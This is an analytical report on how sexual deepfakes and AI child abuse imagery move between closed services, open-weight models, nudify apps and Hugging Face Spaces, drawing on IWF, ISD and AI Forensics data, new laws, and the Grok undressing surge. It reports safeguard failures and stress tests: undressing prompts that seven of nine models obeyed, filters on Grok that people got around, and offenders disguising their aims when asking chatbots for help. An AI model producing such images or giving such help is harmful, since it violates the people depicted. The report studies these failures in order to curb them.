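Developers can also try to suppress an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. Most methods fail against carefully worded prompts or a little further training, but Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Before publishing the weights, a developer can ask testers to fine-tune the model for sexual images and see how hard it is, or offer the model as a hosted service and watch how people misuse it. None of the ten video developers reported doing either.

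The safeguards developers reported do not closely match how their models were used. Alibaba wrote that it had filtered the training data for Wan 2.1, but Wan became a favourite for sexual video. Mochi 1's developer mentioned no safeguards, yet the model received only 0.2% of the hits on the sexual forums and 4% on the ordinary ones. Image quality, ease of use or undisclosed safeguards might explain the difference. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for details and got one brief reply.

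Critics of built-in safeguards reply that fine-tuning can restore whatever a developer removes. OpenAI's reasoning for DALL-E 2 supports them. It set its filter strictly because teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget something. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always teach a filtered model to produce sexual images, but they maintain that the extra work still deters people, especially teenagers with little technical skill. They cite a parallel from research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%.

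The piracy research suggests that small obstacles matter, but one person can fine-tune a model for thousands of others. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders, whose models were downloaded almost 15 million times, an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. So how much a built-in safeguard deters people depends heavily on what model hubs are willing to host.

Hobbyists made only 186 sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2, which had been filtered. Restoring what the filter had removed may have been difficult, or they may not have bothered because version 1 was still available and already did what they wanted. A clearer test would be a filtered model so much better than its unfiltered predecessors that people had a strong incentive to restore what had been removed.

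### Push from closed services or pull from open models

The timing fits better with open models attracting people than with closed services driving them away. Celebrity variants appeared as soon as Civitai opened, and DALL-E 2 had never allowed sexual images, so its users had not lost that option. Uploads jumped when Flux, a better open model, arrived, and Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to it. They did not check whether any closed service changed its rules in the same months, so new restrictions could explain a smaller part of the increase. Open models would also account for a large share of sexual deepfakes if people chose their tools without regard to the rules, because open systems were already widely used. Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2023 estimate that people were making more images with open systems than with closed ones.

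Closed services probably influenced which tools people chose, because they kept refusing requests for sexual deepfakes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes blocklists and a step in which ChatGPT removes public figures' names from requests. Anyone who wanted a fake of an actress had to use another tool, and the use of Grok for sexual video suggests that some of these people would have accepted a closed one. If so, the bans helped direct demand towards open models, but nothing in the chronology indicates that they increased it. A stricter filter would displace few abusive users from a service that had always refused such requests, but could displace many from one that used to grant them.

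## Why do makers of child abuse imagery prefer open models?

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) read dark-web forums where some people who make AI CSAM discuss their tools. These discussions are better evidence of why people chose a tool than release dates and download counts. The IWF is one of the few hotlines in the world with the authority to search for child abuse imagery as well as respond to reports from the public.

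The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM" in its 2026 report, *Harm without limits*. The IWF uses "open-source" to mean open-weight models, which offenders can train on abuse images and use without any operator seeing.

### From still images to video

Offenders had learned to train their own models by May 2023, nine months after Stable Diffusion became available. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child abuse material, in March 2023 the IWF found a guide that offenders had shared widely on dark-web forums, which explained how to make AI CSAM with a mainstream image model. In May it found another, on training models with a personal collection of abuse images. Such training requires a model the offender can alter, which in practice suggests an open-weight model.

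The IWF published its first report on the subject that October. By then it had seen offenders use AI to turn existing photographs of abuse survivors into new and often more extreme images. Its second report, in July 2024, documented the first fully synthetic videos, which flickered and moved jerkily, and described one offender who had shared links to fine-tuned models of 128 victims. Some of these models have been free to download. The IWF has found several trained on images of a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight.

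In December 2025 analysts examined one dark-web forum and found 202 models on offer. Some reproduced the faces of known victims, child actors, influencers or young athletes, while others produced particular kinds of sexual content. The figure of 202 does not show growth since 2024, because the 2024 figure counted victims in one person's collection, not models.

The IWF's annual counts changed in a more complicated way than its headlines suggest. The table combines figures from the IWF's report and its statistics web page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The approximate 2024 figures come from subtracting the 2025 count from a two-year total of 15,036.

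| Realistic AI CSAM | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 |

The total rose by 14%, according to the IWF press release *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos account for all of that rise, and still images fell by about a third. IWF analysts have the impression that some makers switched from images to video after developers released several open video models in 2025, but the IWF does not record such switches. The fall in still images, if it was real, was brief. The IWF later announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

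The IWF also placed 65% of the videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it assessed in 2025. Mainstream closed services prohibit such content, so this severity is consistent with widespread use of open models, but it doesn't prove which tools the makers used.

### Fear of being traced

According to the 2026 report, IWF analysts have seen offenders advise each other not to use hosted tools, which run on a company's servers, for AI CSAM, and some forums ban members who try. Offenders worry about surveillance and about companies keeping data that could identify them.

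Banning members for trying to get around filters is difficult to explain if filters are the main reason these offenders avoid closed services. Forum members would then be more likely to treat filters as a nuisance, share workarounds and congratulate anyone who succeeded. The ban makes more sense if they think that a member who attracts the attention of a company, and then of the police, could put others at risk. The threat of a ban probably deters some members, because reputation matters in these communities. One man who trains models and shares the results had received more than 3,000 thank-yous on a single forum.

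In early 2026, users of a dark-web forum seemed largely unwilling to use xAI's chatbot Grok, and gave the risk of identification and arrest as their reason. They were unwilling even though Grok was easier to use than most open models and its safeguards were evidently failing, since people were using it to make sexualised images of adults and children. One offender did post 16 images on the forum that January and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine. Three were criminal under UK law, but the IWF could not verify the claim about the tool.

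Avoiding hosted tools has drawbacks for these makers. The IWF cites estimates that open models are several months behind commercial hosted ones, although the gap is shrinking. Its analysts describe makers who use powerful hardware and complicated procedures that can take months to master. They also warn that single applications now produce abuse images with almost no effort, so the months of practice apply to the most elaborate work. Still, a stricter or looser chatbot filter is unlikely to change the habits of offenders who accept worse tools and more work to stay private.

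The forum discussions support the idea that monitoring deters these offenders from using closed services, but they continue to offend using private models. Monitoring may even displace some of them in the strict sense, if they would have used closed services that kept no records and reported nobody. The evidence weakens the simpler explanation that they were using closed services until content filters drove them out.

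However, filtering and monitoring are hard to separate, because the classifier that blocks an image may also alert a human reviewer. An offender who fears being reported is therefore partly afraid of the filter. Filters would also matter more if the fear of tracing disappeared, since the IWF lists unrestricted prompting among the attractions of open models. The IWF's account is also qualitative. It refers to "some forums" without giving their number or size, and forum users may not follow their own advice.

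These offenders object to remote servers more than to closed models as such, so a hosted open-weight model would carry a similar risk for them. Open weights matter to them because such models let them generate images at home.

Some makers do use closed services for tasks that look innocent. IWF analysts found forum members discussing their use of mainstream chatbots for technical help with installing and adjusting open image models, while hiding what the models were for. This fits with a fear of leaving incriminating records, since a question about installing software reveals little on its own. A closed service can therefore contribute to abuse imagery made entirely with an open model. A filter would have trouble stopping this without also refusing hobbyists who ask the same questions.

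### Offenders outside the forums

People who join a dark-web forum have already taken trouble to hide. Those who are less careful, or who don't think of themselves as offenders, may not share the preference for open models, and analysts who study the forums would miss them. OpenAI's reports to the American clearing house include attempts to generate or upload abuse material on a service that keeps records, so some people evidently did not fear being traced or did not think about it.

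The IWF has also found AI CSAM on hosted services with more permissive operators. Over two months in 2025, it handled 17 reports about one website of chatbot characters, where users could act out the abuse of children in text. Most of the images on the site showed girls aged 11 to 13. IWF analysts had no legal power to test whether the site's chatbots had generated them. The IWF says members of the public had reached companion sites of this type by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media.

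These websites are also closed services, and their users were apparently willing to rely on a remote server, at least when the operator seemed to welcome them. So the preference for open models is well supported among users of the forums that analysts read, but much less so among makers of AI CSAM in general.

In the IWF press release, a deputy director of Britain's National Crime Agency says that police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, but she does not say how many of them used AI, or which tools.

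### What the counts leave out

The IWF doesn't break down the 8,029 items by tool. Image files sometimes contain metadata identifying the model and software used to make them, but these are often missing. "Tool of choice" is therefore experienced analysts' judgement about the communities they watch, and it can't be converted into a percentage.

The totals also depend on what the public reports and where analysts search. Reports containing AI CSAM rose by 154% in 2025, while items rose by only 14%. One report can cover many items, and the average fell from about 36 per report to 16. If analysts find a large collection one year and none the next, the total may fall even if offenders are making more. A long film may also count as one video, just as a clip of a few seconds does, and one offender has announced a 30-minute AI film.

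Analysts label an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates that it is. As the images become more realistic, analysts may count more of them as photographs. The IWF accepts that it may therefore have undercounted the AI images among those it assessed.

The IWF's analysts cannot see images that people make and keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted peer-to-peer networks. Surveys suggest how much a hotline may miss. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, the children's charity ECPAT and Interpol, which estimated that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. That figure is not comparable with the IWF's, because the study counted children and relied on what they disclosed, whereas the IWF counts files that its analysts have found and assessed. Still, a change of a few thousand files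 in the IWF's count could easily reflect a change in what analysts happened to find.

The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large to dismiss in this way, and the analysts' comments on quality are a further reason not to. The cause is less certain. The IWF says only that new open video models "may also have contributed", along with where analysts searched and which reports they received. If a large closed service had tightened its rules in early 2025, the jump could easily have been mistaken for displacement.

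### Laws against image generators

British law already prohibits making, possessing or sharing AI CSAM, but having a model fine-tuned to produce it was not an offence until 2026, even if the model reproduced a known victim's face. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

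The Act defines a "thing" to include a program, electronic information or a service. That appears to cover a LoRA file on a home computer as well as a website built to generate abuse images. The Act does not make a general image model illegal because someone could misuse it. The Home Office factsheet says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models to make abuse material and will not criminalise AI developers. Courts may have to decide how to treat a model that someone adapted for adult pornography but that also produces images of children.

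People have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what the file was, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet companies that store files for users are exempt if they don't know that a file is an abuse-image generator, and they stay exempt if they remove it promptly once they find out. This gives a model hub a strong reason to act on complaints, but the exemption doesn't require it to search for such files.

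The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The generator offence did not take effect automatically. Under the Act's commencement section, the Secretary of State must set a start date for England and Wales, Scottish ministers for Scotland, and the Department of Justice for Northern Ireland. In late August the official online text still marked the offence as "prospective", or not yet in force, in all three jurisdictions.

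The European Union was still negotiating a new version of its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse when the IWF published its report in March 2026. The proposal would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce abuse material. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted an exemption for personal use of AI-generated material. The IWF regards this as a potential loophole. It would matter because the forums recommend generating images privately.

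In the United States, as of the same month, no federal law explicitly prohibited the generators. Federal prosecutors can charge someone who makes AI CSAM under child abuse laws if the images depict a real child, and under obscenity laws if they are entirely synthetic. One federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of such material, but not its production. The IWF counts 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material, though these laws don't necessarily ban the tools used to make it.

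Nobody has measured how laws against generators affect the amount of abuse. The British government announced its offence in February 2025, and ten months later analysts found 202 models on the forum. This does not show that the announcement failed, because the forum might have had more models without it, and British law has little effect on members in other countries.

The new offence could make prosecution easier when police already have someone's computer, since they could bring a charge for the model even if they found no images. It could also help investigators work across borders if other countries adopt similar laws. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse material. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the work exceptionally difficult.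 But these laws don't make it easier to see what someone does on a private computer, and the forum discussions suggest that offenders pay close attention to the chance of being caught.

The law may have more effect on distribution. The Act also makes it an offence to run or maintain a website with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, which could apply to people who run a forum that offers models. The Home Office factsheet describes offenders who sell models at a large profit, and cutting off their income might discourage them. In one forum community, however, IWF analysts found that leading creators usually gave their images and videos away, at least in public, in return for praise. Closing the forum would therefore affect these creators much more than stopping payments.

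The 202 model files found in the forum in December 2025 could serve as a baseline if analysts repeat the count there after the offence takes effect. They would also need forums with few British members for comparison. Even then, they could not tell whether any missing files had moved into private chats.

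## What role do nudify apps play?

People who make abuse imagery on dark-web forums put up with worse tools and months of practice to keep their work private, but a man who wants one fake nude of a colleague is unlikely to do the same. If a chatbot refuses him, a nudify app is his easiest alternative, because it requires no technical skill or special hardware. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, reports that a typical site gives away one to five images and then charges 10 to 50 cents for each additional one.

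When a closed service refuses casual users, they are therefore most likely to turn to nudify apps. This is an inference from the apps' convenience, since none of the traffic studies measured whether another tool had refused visitors first.

Nudify apps are easy to find. All six mainstream chatbots that ISD asked for a list refused, but simple searches on Britain's three most used search engines returned links on the first page. Unpaid search results supplied 25% of visits to the ten busiest sites, while 52.5% came directly, for example from people who typed or had saved the address. The direct visits suggest that the sites have many regular customers, but some of those customers may originally have come from closed services, since someone refused by a chatbot would presumably find a site through search and later return directly.

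### Visitors and revenue

Several organisations have counted visits to nudify sites, but they counted different things. ISD cites a 2023 investigation in which Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, covered 34 providers of fake nudes. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports 200 million visits in six months to 16 sites that San Francisco's lawyers sued in 2024. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, gives another count in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

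| Who counted | Period | Sites | Measure | Monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 2023 | 34 | Unique visitors | over 24 million |
| San Francisco | Half a year, 2024 lawsuit | 16 | Visits | about 33 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Visits | over 10 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | Visits | about 54 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | Unique visitors | over 40 million |

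ISD counted five times as much traffic to ten sites as Indicator had a few months earlier, but the two lists must differ a great deal, so the gap may not reflect displacement from Grok. The largest site in ISD's survey had over 9 million unique visitors a month, nearly as many as the total visits to all ten of Indicator's sites. ISD also included face-swap sites and general photo editors if they could sexualise an uploaded picture, so some of their visitors may have wanted ordinary edits. Its table gives one total for the three months, so it is impossible to tell from it whether visits rose after xAI restricted undressing requests to Grok in January 2026.

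The increase from Graphika's 24 million to ISD's 40 million doesn't show how much the market grew, because ISD counted five times as many sites. Comparing San Francisco's 16 sites with Indicator's ten would suggest instead that traffic had fallen by two-thirds. Totals of unique visitors may also count a person who visits three sites three times.

Indicator's comparison over time is more useful. Visits to ten leading sites in October 2025 were only 4% higher than six months earlier. One much-reported site received 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. That is about a million more than its average, while the ten sites together gained roughly 400,000 visits. If this site was among the ten, some of the others probably lost visitors.

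Estimates of revenue are rougher. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites by hand for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, which Indicator published in July 2025, and produced what they believed was the first estimate of the sites' revenue. Indicator gives the upper figure as $36 million a year. ISD found bundles of images from $9.99, and at that price $36 million would represent about 3.6 million purchases, not counting free images.

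The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported a much larger figure for phone apps. According to ISD, in January 2026 the group identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in images. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. These totals cover all uses of the apps, which may include a lot of ordinary photo editing.

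Some nudify sites pay outsiders to bring in customers. One claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of revenue. If the claim is true, these promoters generated at least $6.5 million in sales. The commissions give them a reason to keep promoting the site even if a social network bans the operator's own account.

### Do the apps run on open-weight models?

If a nudify app buys image generation from a closed provider, the provider can discover the misuse and cut off access. An app that runs on a downloaded open-weight model avoids that risk and would keep working if closed services made their filters stricter.

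ISD says the apps typically use general-purpose open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. This is plausible, but ISD's technical survey covered the sites' domain registration, hosting, security certificates and payment systems, and did not identify which model each site used. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also describes apps as easy interfaces to generative models, but this describes how such products work in general.

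Other studies of the business offer little more certainty about which models the services use. Graphika's 2026 report on how they promote themselves and make money, *Don't Look at This Photograph*, identified them by what they offered or advertised and did not test any. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Gibson and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit of paid nudification sites in 2025, covering 20 of them. Such an audit can record what a site sells, but a customer who uploads a photograph and gets a picture back cannot normally tell which model made the picture.

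ISD also mentions DeepNude, a program that predates today's open image models and worked only on women's bodies because its training images showed only women. A current app could run on a specially trained model, an adapted open model or a closed model from a careless provider. Investigators could find out which kind a particular app uses if they obtained its server or source code.

People without technical skill can also use open models by asking someone else to make the image. On one 4chan board, 43% of the posts ISD collected were explicit requests for a fake nude. Users there praise those who fulfil requests as "wizards", and some makers advertise ways to pay them. The guides and links on 4chan mostly lead to open software, while those on X lead to commercial sites. Someone refused by a chatbot could therefore get an image from a stranger's open-weight model without paying an app, though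 he would have to post the woman's photograph publicly.

### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Clearer evidence about the models comes from Hugging Face. The hub hosts files to download and also "Spaces", small web applications that let anyone run a model in a browser, often for free. A Space can be as convenient as a nudify app. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published a study of Spaces, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

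The researchers first looked for safeguards. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output before showing it to the user, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Because the audit covered only the Spaces' own code, it could not detect safeguards inside the models.

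The researchers then identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plainly worded request to undress the person. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers did not try to get around refusals.

Press accounts are unclear about what the researchers tested. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test of popular Spaces, and The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* refers to image-editing tools. According to the report, the researchers used the Spaces to choose models, which they then prompted. The result therefore does not show that seven of nine public Spaces undressed someone, although most of them probably would have if they had as few filters as the rest. Nine models is also a small sample from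 a platform with 1.5 million Spaces.

To see what people wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each prompt but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different prompts in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual prompts, 83% (about 655) asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of these people were women. About 53 prompts targeted a minor; both counts are calculated from the percentages. Only 3.6% of requests concerned recognisable people.

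Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high, because people looking for an unfiltered tool may try any new Space, while people who want to remove a background can stay with a familiar editor. Users who saw the error may also have reworded their request and tried again, and each retry counted as another prompt. The researchers recorded no accounts or other identifying details, so they do not know how many people sent the prompts or how many of those people a closed service had already refused. They also could not tell how many pictures showed real people.

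Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin showed the company their findings before publication and incorporated some of its feedback, but their report does not describe the company's reply. On 30 July the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked in a letter what review Hugging Face carried out before a Space became public. In August, AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face could presumably use a similar test to screen Spaces before people find them.

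People refused by stricter services can also turn to hosted tools made for ordinary purposes. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a study in which researchers tested 155 face-swap apps by hand. They found that 109 could make sexual deepfakes and that 16 more refused only some of their attempts. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that the underlying models were not designed to prevent this and that neither the developers nor the stores took the necessary precautions.

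### App stores and advertising

Apple and Google have repeatedly removed nudify apps from their stores. Each removed more than two dozen after the Tech Transparency Project's January 2026 report, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. ISD still found many in both stores in March. In April, after the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* identified more, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. When ISD repeated its March searches in June, it found none.

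In July, David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. He relied on a California law against knowingly helping people make sexual deepfakes. Google suspended all five. Apple removed three and told four other developers to correct violations or risk removal, according to The Indian Express' *AI 'nudify' apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US*.

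ISD's searches in June returned no results, but they may have missed disguised apps. That autumn, AI Forensics found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and other harmless services. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* explains that the apps revealed their deepfake functions only under certain conditions, apparently including when a user installed them through an ad for those functions. In September, 27 of the apps were available on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. The network seems to have been publishing apps for about a year, so some were probably in the stores in June, and a search for "nudify" or "undress" would not have found them.

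Google removed most of the network's apps, and Apple removed 19 after *Wired* contacted it. The operators had at one point registered about 30 new websites a week. The reports show that other apps, some of them disguised, replaced those removed, but they do not compare downloads before and after the removals. Fewer people may be using these apps now that they are harder to find.

Meta has also tried to stop nudify services from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and sued a Hong Kong-based operator in 2025, but the advertisements continued. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools after 10 September that year, bringing its 2025 count to more than 25,000. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that many of the advertisers he identified by early September 2026 were repeat offenders whom Meta could easily have detected. The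 monthly number of advertisements may have fallen between 2025 and 2026, but both years' totals are minimums and depend on how thoroughly the journalists searched.

Even eliminating advertising entirely might reduce traffic only modestly. Display advertising accounted for 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites ISD examined, and links on social media for 3.6%. The indirect effect could be larger, because someone who discovers a site through an advertisement may later return by typing its address.

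### Lawsuits and bans

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024. Indicator found that traffic to ten leading sites was almost unchanged over six months in 2025, which suggests that the market survived. This finding does not show what happened to the 16 sites in the lawsuit, some of which may have closed or lost visitors to sites the city had not sued.

Operators often have another site ready. ISD examined 28 sites in detail and found at least 12 groups of web addresses with identical browser icons, and each group appeared to share an operator. Closing one address may therefore send customers to another site run by the same operator. Undressing bots on Telegram often tell users where to go if the platform removes the bot. ISD cites a 2024 *Wired* investigation that found new bots quickly replaced those Telegram had deleted.

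The sites share a small number of suppliers. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery services to 62 of their 85 sites, and ISD found that 104 of its 181 sites used Cloudflare. Cloudflare could disrupt a large part of the market at once by withdrawing its services. But ISD thinks operators could quickly move to other providers unless several suppliers acted together.

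Creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult has been an offence in Britain since 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in April, also prohibits supplying nudify tools. On 1 April, before Parliament had finished passing the Act, 163 of ISD's 181 sites appeared to be accessible from the UK. ISD estimates that the ten busiest sites received 3.1 million British visits between December and February. Researchers could compare later traffic with that figure, though the creation offence was already in force for part of that period.

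The European Union's ban on nudify apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. It prohibits companies from placing an AI system on the market to make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). It also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against such use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

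Most of the largest nudify sites were still available on the day the EU's ban began. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that people in at least two EU countries could reach nine of the biggest ones. Mantzarlis and Shultz had uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten most popular sites. Eight removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* report. The only visible protection on the sites was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

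A test on the first day of the EU ban shows that nudify app operators did not leave voluntarily, but it cannot show whether enforcement will reduce traffic. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the required regulators, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The European Commission had only just asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudify apps off their services, and its guidance on the ban was still a draft.

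The ban's effect on open models is also uncertain. The Next Web reports the argument that the ban will miss the tools on Hugging Face, but it covers AI systems as well as apps, so a Space without safeguards could be prohibited. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly, along with "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool beside a named person's biography or portrait. They found such pages for 22 members of the European Parliament.

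If regulators closed the main sites, some customers would probably look for an unblocked site or ask someone on a forum, and a few might learn to run an open model. Visits to the closed sites would fall in all these cases, so web traffic alone would not show how many customers had given up.

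## What happened when Microsoft and xAI tightened their image tools?

Microsoft and xAI each restricted a popular closed service after people used it to make sexual deepfakes. These cases come closer to a test of displacement than DALL-E 2, which had never allowed sexual images.

Microsoft tightened the filters on Designer, its free image tool, after AI-made pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely in January 2024. Press reports at the time linked some of the images to Designer, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* names the incident as one of those that drew public attention to the problem. Nobody seems to have published a count of sexual deepfakes made with Designer before and after the change, or to have followed the people who made them. Those people may have found new ways past the filters, moved to another tool or lost interest.

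The xAI case left far more evidence, mainly because Grok, the company's chatbot, posted its images in public.

### From the surge to the paywall

Grok has its own account on X, xAI's social network. Anyone on X could ask the account to alter a picture, and it would post the result publicly. On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk, who controls both companies, announced a feature for editing pictures and videos with Grok, according to Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026), a running timeline of the affair. The feature worked on other people's posts without their permission. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and girls.

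On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Another edition of the article, The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, puts the peak at nearly 600,000 a day. These totals include harmless images.

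On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, who could still use them to undress people in images. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*).

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, also criticised the paywall but saw some use in it. CIR's *Grok'd* argues that subscribers are easier to trace because they give billing details, and that banned users will find it harder to return. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert whom Nolan interviewed, was not convinced. He said that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing them helps only after the image exists. Ashley St.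 Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, said many of the accounts that targeted her were already verified. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

Anyone could still use Grok's website without paying or logging in. A CIR employee uploaded a childhood photograph, and Grok returned a version showing the child in a bikini. On the day the paywall began, CIR's analysts found within 15 minutes two methods that people were using on X to get child abuse images from Grok.

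### How many of the images were sexual?

Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, analysed the images that Grok posted to X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) first reported. These images made up 85% of Grok's output. Five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour over the same period, according to Nolan. It is unclear whether 79 is the average for each site or for all five together, so Grok's rate was either 17 or 85 times their combined rate.

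Oh's figures also imply that Grok posted about 189,000 images of all kinds that day, less than 40% of the daily average in the New York Times data. Unless 5 January was an unusually quiet day, the two analyses must have collected posts differently. Her hourly figure may well be too low.

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and judged 12,995 to be sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up to all 4.6 million gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that seemed to show children.

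These totals are less exact than they look. For a random sample of that size, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 2.97 to 3.03 million for all sexualised images. The range for images of children, about 19,000 to 28,000, is proportionally much wider because that estimate depends on only 101 pictures. Neither range accounts for classification errors. The Decoder describes the analysis as AI-assisted, while in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson says the sample was manually reviewed.

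CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling error. It counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH could not tell which pictures were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised or whether the people in them had consented. The total could include a woman's edit of her own beach photograph, or a picture of someone who does not exist. The three million images therefore include an unknown number that are not sexual deepfakes.

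The figure for children needs the same caution. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's definition includes images of children in swimwear, which may or may not be illegal, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material.

Other analyses used narrower definitions or different dates. Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand.

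| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

All four found that such images made up a large share of what Grok posted. Conger and colleagues' lower figure works out to 1.8 million images in nine days.

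### The busiest accounts

CIR studied requests instead of images, collecting 1,625 requests to edit pictures of people in one hour on 7 January. Of these, 72% concerned women. Among the requests about women, 98% were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. Requests about men often aimed to humiliate them. CIR searched by keyword, so its sample over-represents abusive requests and misses abusive requests that used other words.

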